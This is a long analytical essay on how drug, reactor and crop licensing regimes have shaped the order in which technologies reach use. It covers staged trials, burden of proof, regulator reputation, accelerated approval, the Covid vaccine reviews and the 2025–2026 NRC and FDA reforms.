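Almost every American power reactor is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. Supporters of other designs often complain that officials wrote the safety rules with light-water reactors in mind. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, fits this complaint. It was the only privately owned plant of another type that Cohen could find in 1979. Its owner applied for a construction permit in 1966 and waited 23 months, while the average for that year's applications was 13. Most of the others came within about five months of the average. Cohen expected staff to take longer over an unfamiliar design, but one case isn't enough to establish how much longer.

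By then light-water reactors had a large lead. The Navy had developed the design for submarines, and the federal government spent two decades helping to commercialize it. General Electric and Westinghouse then lost up to an estimated $1 billion on the plants they sold at fixed prices. The first big wave of orders followed, before the AEC had published most of its detailed guidance.

The AEC was also open to other designs. It gave the fast breeder near Detroit a permit despite its own advisers' doubts, and federal spending on advanced reactors kept growing after 1966, when the government stopped paying to develop light-water ones. Light-water reactors would almost certainly have come first even if licensing had treated every design alike.

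Licensing probably made established reactor designs harder to replace. An application for several identical reactors took little longer than an application for one, so a utility had good reason to reuse a design that officials had already accepted. Anyone who proposed a new design paid for scrutiny that could also benefit the next applicant. On Ehrlich's figures, a ten-month wait would have cost about $28 million before inflation, or just over 2% of the price of a large reactor. That seems too little to have deterred developers by itself, but they also had to worry about requirements that might not suit their designs at all. Congress's order for Part 53 suggests that it took the problem seriously.

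### Coal in place of nuclear power

When a reactor is late, its owner has to find the electricity somewhere else, often by running older plants for longer. The board that approved the second Nine Mile Point reactor accepted that the utility could use the reactor to close older, less efficient plants even if demand did not grow.

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants because of safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini reported in 2017 that coal plants in the region supplied most of the missing power and that particle pollution rose in the counties around those coal plants. Birth weights fell in the places most affected, which suggests that the extra pollution may have harmed babies.

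These reactors already had licences, and the region had plenty of coal plants to use instead, so the result doesn't show what replaced every reactor that was late or never built. Many reactors cancelled in the 1970s needed no replacement because the demand growth utilities had planned for never came. Where demand did grow, some utilities would probably have built reactors instead of new coal plants if licensing had been quicker and cheaper. The number of such reactors is uncertain because licensing was only one of the obstacles.

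Reactor licensing gave coal power more years in use, but in most places it did not change which technology arrived first, because coal power is much older than nuclear power. Of these cases, this is the one where licensing most plausibly favoured the more dangerous technology, because a coal plant pollutes the air even when it works properly.

### Engineered crops and irradiated crops

Plant breeders can produce new traits by exposing seeds to radiation, which changes their genes at random, and keeping the useful plants. Genetic engineers insert a gene they have chosen. Breeders have made crops that tolerate weedkillers both by inducing mutations and by inserting genes, but the European Union requires special approval for engineered crops and exempts those produced by older mutation methods. Canada looks at whether a trait is new, however the breeder produced it.

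Long waits for approval can stop investment. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites a study by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda, who found that companies suspended investment when decisions on new crops took more than six years. It also cites work on new food ingredients, where authorisation typically takes 12 to 18 months. That wait left companies with an average return of about 21%, within the 15–25% they usually aim for. The two studies cover different markets, but together they suggest that companies will accept a review of about a year and abandon a product if the review takes several years.

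Breeders were irradiating seeds decades before anyone engineered a crop, so the two methods would have arrived in the same order without licensing. But licensing may have changed which method brought a particular trait to farmers first. The European rules on engineered crops exempt mutation breeding, such as irradiation, so a weedkiller-tolerant crop bred that way could reach farmers while an engineered crop with the same trait was still waiting, even if scientists had produced the engineered one first. Many European shoppers and supermarkets also rejected engineered food, which would have held it back even without a law. The exemption does not depend on evidence that a particular irradiated plant is safer. Radiation can make many unplanned changes at once, and breeders may know about only a few of them.

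### Choosing the order on purpose

The FDA deliberately changes the order when it gives a drug priority review. In 2003 the median priority drug was approved about 16 months faster than the median standard drug. A company could therefore submit a priority drug more than a year after a rival submitted a standard one and still expect to reach patients first. Some of the 16-month gap may come from the drugs themselves, because a drug that clearly helps people with no other treatment is easier to approve. The official deadlines were only four months apart, so the deliberate part of the gap may have been much smaller.

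Another incentive is orphan status, which Congress created in 1983 for drugs that treat rare diseases. The main reward is seven years in which competitors may not sell the same drug for the same disease. This period begins at approval, so a long trial does not use it up as it uses up a patent. Budish and colleagues suggest extending this approach to drugs in general, and calculate that society would gain most by giving longer protection to products that take longer to test. Companies have brought many more orphan drugs to market since 1983, but better genetics and the very high prices that insurers pay for some of these drugs also made rare diseases more attractive. The law probably moved some rare-disease drugs ahead of drugs for common conditions, though it is hard to say how many.

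Priority review vouchers work less directly. David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffrey Moe proposed the scheme in 2006, and Congress adopted it the following year. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for a faster review of another drug. It can use the voucher or sell it. The neglected disease benefits only because the voucher is worth money, since the faster review goes to whichever drug will earn the most from an early launch, which could be another treatment for high cholesterol.

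How much research investment a voucher for faster FDA review attracts depends on the value of the time it saves. Budish and colleagues estimate that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7–23%. If a voucher saves four months, as the official deadlines imply, investment in the drug that uses it would rise by roughly 2–8%. A voucher can also delay other drugs if the FDA has no spare reviewers. In 2025 the agency began offering another kind of voucher, for national priorities. All of these incentives speed up the favoured product, but none makes a company with a dangerous product wait until someone else is selling a protective one.

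## Which design features made licensing effective?

A government that wants to use licences to introduce technologies in a chosen order first needs licences that companies can't easily get round. A licence can be effective by keeping a product out of use until officials have examined it, and also if the wait produces knowledge that changes their decision. But a licence can delay a product without producing such knowledge. The long wait for a licensing board at Forked River, for example, delayed the reactor but produced no new knowledge about its safety.

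The history of drugs and reactors points to seven features that matter, and the best way to judge each one is to look at a case where it was missing or weak:

| Feature | What it contributes | Where it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| A product that officials can recognise | Sellers can't avoid review by relabelling it | Dietary supplements, off-label prescribing |
| A point of control | Unlicensed products struggle to reach users | Compounded medicines |
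| Burden of proof on the applicant | The company has to look for harm | Dietary supplements |
| Use that grows only as evidence grows | A mistake harms fewer people | Drugs just after approval |
| Power to refuse and withdraw | Officials can act on what they learn | Military reactors |
| Skilled technical staff | Officials can check the company's claims | Aircraft tests run by manufacturers |
| A reputation at stake | Officials have a reason to resist pressure | The early AEC |

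### Recognising the product

A drug is easy to recognise by its ingredient and dose. Reactors are even easier to recognise because they are few, large and do not move.

The boundary of licensing is weaker when it depends on how the seller describes the product. Dietary supplements escape review as long as their labels make no untested health claims. Danzon and Keuffel note that a 1994 law leaves the makers responsible for the safety of their products. Licensing fails both tests of effectiveness for supplements, since they go straight on sale and their makers have little reason to run trials.

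Off-label prescribing means giving a licensed drug for a use that the FDA hasn't reviewed. It is legal, although the company can't promote the drug for that use. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed two licensed appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together, although the FDA had examined each drug separately and had never approved the combination. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported heart valve damage in 24 women who had taken it, and fenfluramine left the market that year.

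A ban on off-label use would have drawbacks. Some diseases are so rare that nobody will ever run a large trial, and doctors can act on new research long before a company applies for approval of a new use. But if doctors already prescribe a drug for a new use, the company has less reason to pay for a trial that might go badly, so the evidence for that use may never be collected.

### Points of control

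The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces much of the FDA's power to its control over marketing to doctors. A company that can't market a drug to doctors can't sell much of it. The 1938 law strengthened this control by requiring patients to get a prescription for many drugs. Insurers add another check, because they can refuse to pay for an approved drug that they don't think is useful. A power reactor is nearly impossible to run in secret, because its owner has to buy specialised fuel from a small number of suppliers and connect the plant to the grid.

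Compounding illustrates the danger of letting sellers bypass these gates. A pharmacist compounds a medicine by preparing it for a particular patient, for example as a liquid for a child who can't swallow tablets. The FDA does not approve these preparations, which made sense when each pharmacy made only a few, but some pharmacies came to operate more like factories. In 2012 the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts shipped contaminated steroid injections to clinics in many states. About 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died. The steroid was a familiar drug, but the pharmacy had avoided the manufacturing checks that an ordinary drug company would have faced.

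Congress tightened the rules in 2013, but pharmacies could still use the exemption on a large scale. When the weight-loss drug semaglutide ran short in the early 2020s, pharmacies could legally make copies, and they sold them in large numbers until the FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025. Insurers often refused to cover the drug for weight loss, so many patients were already paying for it themselves and could buy an unapproved copy without an insurer's approval. An exemption meant for individual patients needs a limit on quantity because it can otherwise become a second market.

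### Who has to look for harm

Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that Americans bought as a weight-loss supplement, shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limits on the dose. But the agency had to show that the supplement was too risky, and it did not ban ephedra until 2004. Under the drug laws, the makers would have had to show that ephedra was safe before selling it, as Merrell had to with thalidomide.

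A company may also prefer not to know whether its product is harmful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harm. The more the firm spends on investigation, the more likely it is to discover the harm and the less likely it is to finish the product. The model describes a world without licences, where the regulator can act only after launch. The regulator can then investigate the product, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product.

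Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions after launch remove the firm's reason to investigate harm beforehand. When the expected harm is modest and the regulator leaves products of unknown harm on sale, discovering the harm can only lead to a fine, so the firm doesn't look for it. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown harm. The firm could avoid the ban by measuring the harm itself, but the most efficient fines would take all of its profit, so it still doesn't look. To give the firm a reason to investigate, a government has to accept a rule that would otherwise be too strict, such as a power to ban products without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small.

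A licence has a similar effect, because no one can sell an untested product. A company therefore can't gain by staying ignorant, though it may still gain by hiding what it finds. The model leaves out this problem by assuming that the company's findings become public.

### What a small trial saves

Staged permission lets a few people use a product before many do. Suppose a product seriously injures 1 user in 100, and 100,000 people would use it in its first year. If the company sold it at once, it would injure about 1,000 of them. A one-year trial on 300 people would injure about three, and the chance of seeing at least one injury would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

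Suppose the product prevents a serious illness in 1 of every 1,000 users each year. If it is safe, delaying it by a year for a trial allows 100 preventable illnesses among 100,000 users. If an injury and an illness are equally bad, and doctors would notice the harm after a year of ordinary sales, the trial is worthwhile when the product has more than roughly a 10% chance of being harmful. If doctors would need three years, the threshold falls to about 4%. Trials are therefore most valuable for harms that are hard to spot in ordinary use.

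The injuries also have to stand out in the trial. Three cases of sudden liver failure would alarm researchers, but three heart attacks among 300 elderly patients might be a coincidence. Researchers need a comparison group, and often a larger trial, to tell whether the drug caused the heart attacks.

If the trial finds no injuries at all, officials can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100. The general rule is to divide three by the number of people who have used the product safely. The table applies this rule to three stages, each ten times larger than the last:

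| People exposed so far, with no injuries | Risk is probably below | Most injuries likely if the next stage is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |

Increasing the number of people tenfold at each stage keeps the likely worst case at about 30 injuries, while jumping from 300 people straight to 300,000 would raise it to 3,000. American drug trials roughly follow the gradual pattern until approval, when the limit on numbers ends and a popular drug can reach millions of people. Reactor builders can take fewer small steps because tests on a small model core provide limited information about a full-sized one.

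### Limits that move with the evidence

Some dangers appear only with time. A drug that causes cancer after ten years will look safe in a one-year trial, however many people take part. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should act when people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Expanding its use is risky because the expansion may be irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

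In one model, a company chooses how fast to expand and may know more than the regulator. It also bears less of the harm than society does, or gains more from success. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and changes it as evidence arrives. The company can't exceed the maximum and pays nothing while it stays below it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately knows. A company this eager to expand will stop below the limit only if it sees a good reason to wait, and society benefits from that caution. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that a technology that is bad for society is at least somewhat bad for the company too, so the guarantee does not cover a company that profits from a product that harms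 everyone else.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that might turn out to be very harmful. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that use the technology will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the industry cannot switch back

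Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is one, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the technology is worth using only if each year's extra output exceeds 0.5% of the potential loss. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. After 20 years it has fallen to about 8%, and the technology is worth using in more industries.

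In this example, it takes about 40 years for every industry to adopt the technology if its productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption takes longer when growth is faster because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage. These figures are only an illustration, and they urge caution about them. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally quickly however few industries use the technology. This often understates the drawbacks of waiting, because some dangers are discovered only through use, as when a drug trial reveals side effects only after somebody takes the drug.

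In the model, companies respond mainly to the losses they would suffer themselves, so an industry whose misuse of the technology would mostly hurt outsiders may adopt it first when it ought to adopt it last. A rule that bars the most dangerous uses until a set date can change this order, provided officials know which uses those are. A single tax on all users only slows adoption.

### Refusing and withdrawing

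A trial can affect a decision only if officials can refuse permission. Officials also need the power to withdraw permission later. In Henry and colleagues' model, which includes both powers, officials begin with an estimate of the probability that a product is good and revise it as evidence arrives. They reject the product if the probability falls to a low threshold, approve it if the probability reaches a high one, and withdraw it after approval if the probability drops to a third threshold between the two.

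For instance, officials might reject a product if they estimate a 20% chance that it is good, approve it at 80% and withdraw it at 40%. At 60%, they would leave an approved product on the market but ask for more tests of an unapproved one. Testing before approval costs money but exposes few people. After approval, evidence accumulates from ordinary use, and withdrawing a good product too soon deprives everyone who was benefiting from it.

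The bar for approval can also be too high. The firm pays for the tests but may receive only part of the benefit of a good product, so it may give up if the regulator demands too much. Henry and colleagues find that when the benefit to everyone else is large enough, officials should approve products sooner, and withdraw them later, than they would if they controlled the testing themselves. Their example is a Covid-19 vaccine.

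In practice, withdrawal is the weaker of the two powers. Henry and colleagues note that side effects are hard to monitor once a drug is on sale, which can prevent the FDA from acting in time. The AI Now Institute also finds that the agency's power drops after a product reaches the market. It helps that drug companies expect to bring the agency more products in future, which gives them a reason to cooperate, though a company with only one product has less reason to do so.

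Ottaviani and Wickelgren work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision, which may be the better policy when an activity is expensive to undo. Reactor owners would have welcomed such a promise in the 1970s because it would have protected them from backfits, or required changes to plants already approved. But it would also have stopped the NRC from ordering better control rooms after Three Mile Island.

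The armed forces can run reactors without a civilian licence, so military reactors provide a test of what happens when no outside body can refuse permission. In January 1961, SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them lifted a control rod too far by hand. The design allowed the movement of that single rod to cause a runaway chain reaction. An independent reviewer might have objected to this, though the Atomic Energy Commission was also overlooking problems in civilian plants at the time.

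The Navy's reactors also operate outside civilian licensing, but the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme for three decades, employed engineers to check the contractors' work in detail. The contrast with SL-1 suggests that expertise and discipline inside an organisation can partly substitute for a licence. Unlike civilian utilities, the Navy was also building many similar reactors for one demanding customer.

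### Staff who can check the evidence

According to the AI Now Institute, FDA staff analyze the data from a company's trials themselves, and their analysis sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. Companies also have to give the agency a large amount of internal documentation, some of which it publishes in a more usable form. The evidence behind one application can therefore help doctors and other researchers, including those working on different drugs.

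Officials don't have to run every test themselves. Figueroa and colleagues argue that whoever can investigate a product's harm most cheaply should usually do so. For aircraft, they say the regulator should take the lead, because manufacturers need their scarce engineers and money for design, and the methods for assessing safety are well established. Henry and colleagues report, however, that since 2005 the American aviation regulator has delegated the testing and certification of many aircraft parts to the industry. This may save time, but the regulator still needs enough expertise to notice when a manufacturer has tested the wrong thing.

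### A reputation to protect

Even skilled officials may give in to pressure if they face no consequences for a wrong approval. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation gives it a reason to be careful. He and his co-authors describe approval as "reputationally irreversible". If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, recalling it quickly will not repair the damage to the agency's reputation and may make it worse, because a recall is an admission of error. If it refuses a good drug, the company can submit better evidence and the FDA can approve it later. The agency therefore has a reason to wait, especially early in a review, when it knows least about the drug.

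The early Atomic Energy Commission had an incentive to avoid delaying reactors, because it also had to promote nuclear power and a delay could look like a failure. The FDA had no comparable duty to make drug companies succeed, so its reviewer Frances Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide without undermining the agency's main purpose.

A regulator's concern for its reputation keeps products off the market, sometimes without producing any new knowledge about them. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that expects others to judge its decisions once they know how a product turned out. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information will arrive.

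The effect also depends on public attention. Carpenter and colleagues found that, among drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, those for diseases with heavy newspaper coverage won approval sooner. An extra 289 Washington Post stories about a disease was associated with a review almost nine months shorter. A well-known group of patients can also make delay embarrassing, while people with an obscure disease have to rely on officials to remember them.

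### The advantage of large companies

Critics of licensing argue that the features that make it effective also protect established companies. Trials are expensive, and a company that has applied before knows what officials want. The AI Now Institute, which generally favours stronger oversight, accepts that the FDA's requirements hinder competition between drug companies. It also worries about staff moving between the agency and the industry, and about user fees, because the FDA has to report its budget regularly to the companies that pay them.

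Carpenter and colleagues found that large companies had a considerable advantage. Fifteen months after applying, companies with annual sales above $13.4 billion had won approval for over 40% of their drugs, compared with 15% for small companies. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never won approval. Earlier studies had missed much of this gap because they included only approved drugs. Adding unapproved drugs more than doubled the estimated effect of company size.

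The evidence that large companies use their political influence to get faster approval is weak. Spending on lobbying had no consistent effect after adjusting for how often a company had applied. Foreign companies, which can't legally contribute to American election campaigns, won approval about two months sooner than domestic ones. Older companies, which should have had more time to build connections, waited longer than younger ones.

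Large companies get their drugs approved faster partly because officials are more familiar with them. A company with six more previous applications than another could expect approval about three months sooner. Officials already know how carefully such a company runs its trials, so they have less to find out. In Carpenter's theory, familiarity can help even a company whose safety record is slightly below average, because officials know what to expect. Familiarity and the tendency to speed up the first drugs for a disease together account for up to 70% of the large companies' advantage.

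This doesn't rule out the possibility that the FDA favours large companies, because the data cover only drugs that reached the application stage and so omit small companies that ran out of money during trials. The lobbying figures also cover only 1997 and 1998. But if familiarity is the main cause, a regulator can reduce the advantage without demanding less evidence, for example by publishing what it expects from applicants. After Congress introduced user fees and deadlines in 1992, the effect of previous applications fell by about half. The advantage of size did not shrink, however, so large companies must have had other strengths that faster reviews did not offset.

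## How easily is a licensing regime loosened?

A licence can become much easier to get without Congress repealing anything. Officials can accept evidence that arrives sooner, spend less time checking it, or rely on another agency's judgement. They have tended to do this when delays hurt people who could put pressure on them. At the FDA, the pressure came from dying patients and later from a pandemic. The NRC now answers to a government that wants much more electricity and fears depending on rival countries for it.

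### AIDS and accelerated approval

In the mid-1980s most people with AIDS died within about two years of diagnosis, so a drug that took ten years to test was no use to them. In October 1988 roughly a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. They wanted access to experimental drugs and a say in how researchers tested them, and many had studied the science closely enough to argue with officials about trial design.

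The FDA had already shown that it could move quickly. It approved AZT in 1987, less than four months after the company applied, because 19 patients on the placebo had died in a trial, compared with one on the drug. It went further in 1991 with the next HIV drug, didanosine, when it accepted a change in the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as evidence before anyone had shown that patients lived longer. In December 1992 it adopted a general rule, called accelerated approval, that allowed this kind of evidence.

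A drug can qualify for accelerated approval if it treats a serious condition and seems to offer something that existing treatments do not. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial while it sells the drug. If an effect on the surrogate appears after one year and an effect on survival takes five, patients get the drug four years earlier, but for those four years nobody knows whether it helps them.

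Early approval worked for HIV drugs, because later trials confirmed that drugs which suppress the virus keep people alive. It worked badly for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which the FDA approved in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company fought to keep selling the drug, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. A company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. In December 2022, thirty years after the original rule, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal simpler.

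Patients sometimes wanted more evidence before a drug was approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders came out of the protest movement, urged the FDA not to give the HIV drug saquinavir accelerated approval without a larger trial. Its members had seen earlier drugs reach the market quickly but help people only for a while.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines skipped, and what they did not

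Covid-19 made delay costly to almost everyone at once. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. In March, a senior federal scientist and the drug industry's trade association both expected a vaccine to take at least a year. The FDA authorised Pfizer's on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Companies and officials saved time in different ways:

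| Approach | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped | Trial phases | Later phases began before earlier ones had fully reported |
| Overlapped | Manufacturing | Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked |
| Shortened | Safety follow-up | The FDA asked for a median of two months after the last dose, not the six it wanted for full approval |
| Shortened | Review | The FDA took three weeks over Pfizer's application |
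| Kept | Pivotal trials | About 44,000 people joined Pfizer's randomised trial and 30,000 joined Moderna's |
| Kept | Outside advice | An independent committee discussed the results in public before each authorisation |

Overlapping the steps mostly put money at risk, because the government and the companies would have had to throw away the doses if a vaccine had failed. The shorter follow-up did produce less evidence. In 2021 doctors found that the vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but this was so rare that six months of follow-up in the same trials would probably have missed it too.

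The emergency law set a very low standard, allowing the FDA to authorise a product that "may be effective". The agency used it to authorise the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 on thin evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. FDA staff chose to set a much higher standard for the vaccines.

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates what a six-month delay to such a vaccine would cost the United States. His simpler method counts only deaths:

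0.5 years × 500,000 deaths a year × $2.1 million × 0.9 = about $0.47 trillion

The 0.9 is the vaccine's effectiveness at preventing death, and the $2.1 million is the value he places on avoiding one death. He sets this value well below the usual figure of about $10 million because those who died of Covid-19 were mostly old or ill and had, on average, about four years of healthy life left, compared with 19 for the general population.

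His second method adds the cost of everything people gave up to avoid infection, such as work and schooling. He assumes that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and reduce private production by 25.4%. If a vaccine raised production by 3–10% and cut deaths by one-third to two-thirds, delaying it by six months would cost $0.68–2.05 trillion.

Most of that range comes from the choice between 3% and 10% for lost activity. Six months is also an assumption, not a measurement of how long the FDA held the vaccines back. Mulligan argues that a delay in approval delays manufacturing and distribution by about as much, but if the FDA had approved the vaccines six months earlier, there would have been almost no doses to distribute. Companies had supplied about 14 million by the end of December. The calculation also assumes everyone already knows that the vaccine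 works, which nobody knew in June 2020. Even so, his lowest figure comes to about $18 billion a week, which helps explain why the government was willing to spend about $20 billion on speeding up the vaccines.

### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

Faster reactor licensing had broad support before President Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2, according to Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2024). It cut fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. For combined licences at or next to existing nuclear sites, it set a timetable of 18 months for the safety and environmental reviews and 25 months for the final decision, though only "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the law firm Pillsbury. By the end of November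 2025 the NRC had completed 30 of the 36 actions it was tracking under the Act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The Turkey Point review took eight and a half years. Both periods start at the first required step, and the NRC can stop the clock only if the applicant is at fault.

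The order enforces these limits by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, which gives them more force than many legal deadlines. A 1984 law, for example, gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic copy of a drug but set no penalty, and Mulligan notes that the median approval took 42 months in 2015. But if a safety question about a reactor is still open after 18 months, the commissioners can refuse the licence or grant it without an answer, and the order leaves little doubt that the president would prefer them to grant it.

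The order blames the NRC for the fact that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It leaves out the slump in electricity demand, which had already stopped most new reactor orders by 1975. The order also told the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, cut staff, shrink its advisory committee on reactor safety, and reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. But the order has to operate "consistent with applicable law", so it could not remove the safety finding that the Atomic Energy Act requires.

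### Which reactor rules are final?

The NRC normally handles three to six rule changes a year and takes five to seven years over each. In May 2026 it had 33 under way, as POWER (2026) reported in a review of the order's first year. These are the main ones for new reactors:

| Rule | Main change | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | A licensing route for any type of reactor, with more use of risk assessment | Final in March 2026 |
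| Part 57 | A simpler route for small reactors that companies build in large numbers | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Licensing overhaul | 17 sets of changes to existing rules | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Radiation protection | An end to the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Demonstration data | Applicants can use earlier federal approvals of test reactors | Final in October 2026 |
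| Hearing deadlines | Fixed completion dates for contested hearings | Final, for hearings announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Advisory committee | Fewer compulsory reviews by outside experts | Due in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |

Part 53 came out about 21 months before Congress's deadline. Part 57 would cover reactors that hold no more than ten metric tons of fuel and could expose someone at the edge of a controlled area around the plant to no more than one rem of radiation, roughly three years of natural background.

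POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the 553-page July package. It would make it harder for the NRC to demand design changes during construction, which greatly raised costs in the 1970s. It would also direct safety assessments towards "credible, realistic risks", so officials would have to decide in advance which accidents are credible. The separate radiation proposal would keep numerical dose limits but drop the duty to reduce doses further where reasonable. The NRC says this duty has led to excessive caution at very low doses.

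The hearing rule may save less time than its supporters hope, because most of the delay in the 1970s came from the regulatory staff's own questions. Under the rule, a hearing starts soon after a board accepts an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the NRC expects most hearings to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Opponents who find a problem late may have to meet a stricter test to raise it. The NRC did drop two proposals after public comments, one to limit representation by non-lawyers and one to make opponents argue their full case before a board had agreed to hear it.

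The 18-month deadline for rewriting the regulations passed on 23 November 2026 with the work unfinished. In July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for a final vote on the licensing package around the end of the year or early in 2027. Part of the delay came from the White House, which now reviews the NRC's draft rules. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reported that a long-awaited rule on fusion had been held up in that review for months.

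### Test reactors and commercial reactors

The faster process has so far produced permits and experiments but no new commercial power plant. By May 2026 the NRC had given the developer TerraPower a construction permit for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant, and renewed 18 operating licences. POWER describes the Kemmerer permit as the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. TerraPower still has to finish the plant and get permission to run it.

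Seven small test reactors also reached criticality in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and a reactor can reach it while producing almost no power. Antares, the first private developer to reach criticality, has already dismantled its reactor and plans to run a successor at full electrical power in 2027.

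Five of the seven came through pilot programmes at the Department of Energy, which authorised the tests so that the companies did not need an NRC licence. Antares reached criticality less than ten months after the department selected it. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the department both promotes nuclear power and decides whether a reactor is safe. There is a good argument for allowing this dual role with small test reactors, because the stakes are lower than with commercial plants.

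The demonstration data rule lets applicants for commercial licences draw on these tests. Trump's order had asked the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that some of the evidence could be classified and that these departments accept different levels of risk. The final rule does not go as far as the order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the NRC as saying that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". The text of the rule requires applicants to show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and to account for any changes in design, site or hazards.

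That assurance depends on having people who can do the review. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted roughly 2,800 full-time posts at the agency at the start of 2025, so the net loss was about 16%. The alliance, which wants more reactors, calls the departures "highly concerning" because many of those who left had more than a decade's experience. A Trump administration official said in November 2025 that the agency would grow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025), but the budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts.

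The commissioners have also become less independent. Camacho (2026), in *How The NRC Lost Its Independence*, reports that Trump fired a Democratic commissioner and replaced the chair. If the NRC and the White House cannot agree on a draft rule, the president decides. Steve Burns, a former chair, told E&E News that the reviews had made the agency's work less transparent. There is no evidence yet that any of this has led the NRC to license an unsafe reactor, but so few new reactors have been built that such evidence could hardly exist.

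### Drug reviews in one or two months

The FDA loosened its own process in 2025 without waiting for Congress. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a national priority voucher that would cut a drug's review from 10–12 months to one or two. A product could qualify by, for example, meeting a large unmet need, being affordable, or being made in the United States. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

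Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told The Scientist that the FDA was already the fastest drug regulator in the world. He doubted that its reviewers could reanalyse a company's data in one or two months without cutting corners. Critics suspected favouritism, because some vouchers went to companies that had met Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. A council that included political appointees discussed each application, but the FDA's usual drug centres still made the final decision.

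In February 2026 Makary and a colleague announced that the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. Under roughly the usual standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. A single trial could offer the same protection only if officials demanded a much more convincing result. Fewer trials can also mean fewer patients. If the number falls from 3,000 to 1,500, the chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 drops from 26% to 14%.

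The change may be smaller than it sounds. The FDA had long accepted single trials sometimes, particularly for rare diseases, and it can still ask for a second. Kesselheim objected that the agency had no reason to give up some of its bargaining power in advance. Makary announced the policy in a medical journal rather than in a formal regulation, which left companies unsure what reviewers would accept.

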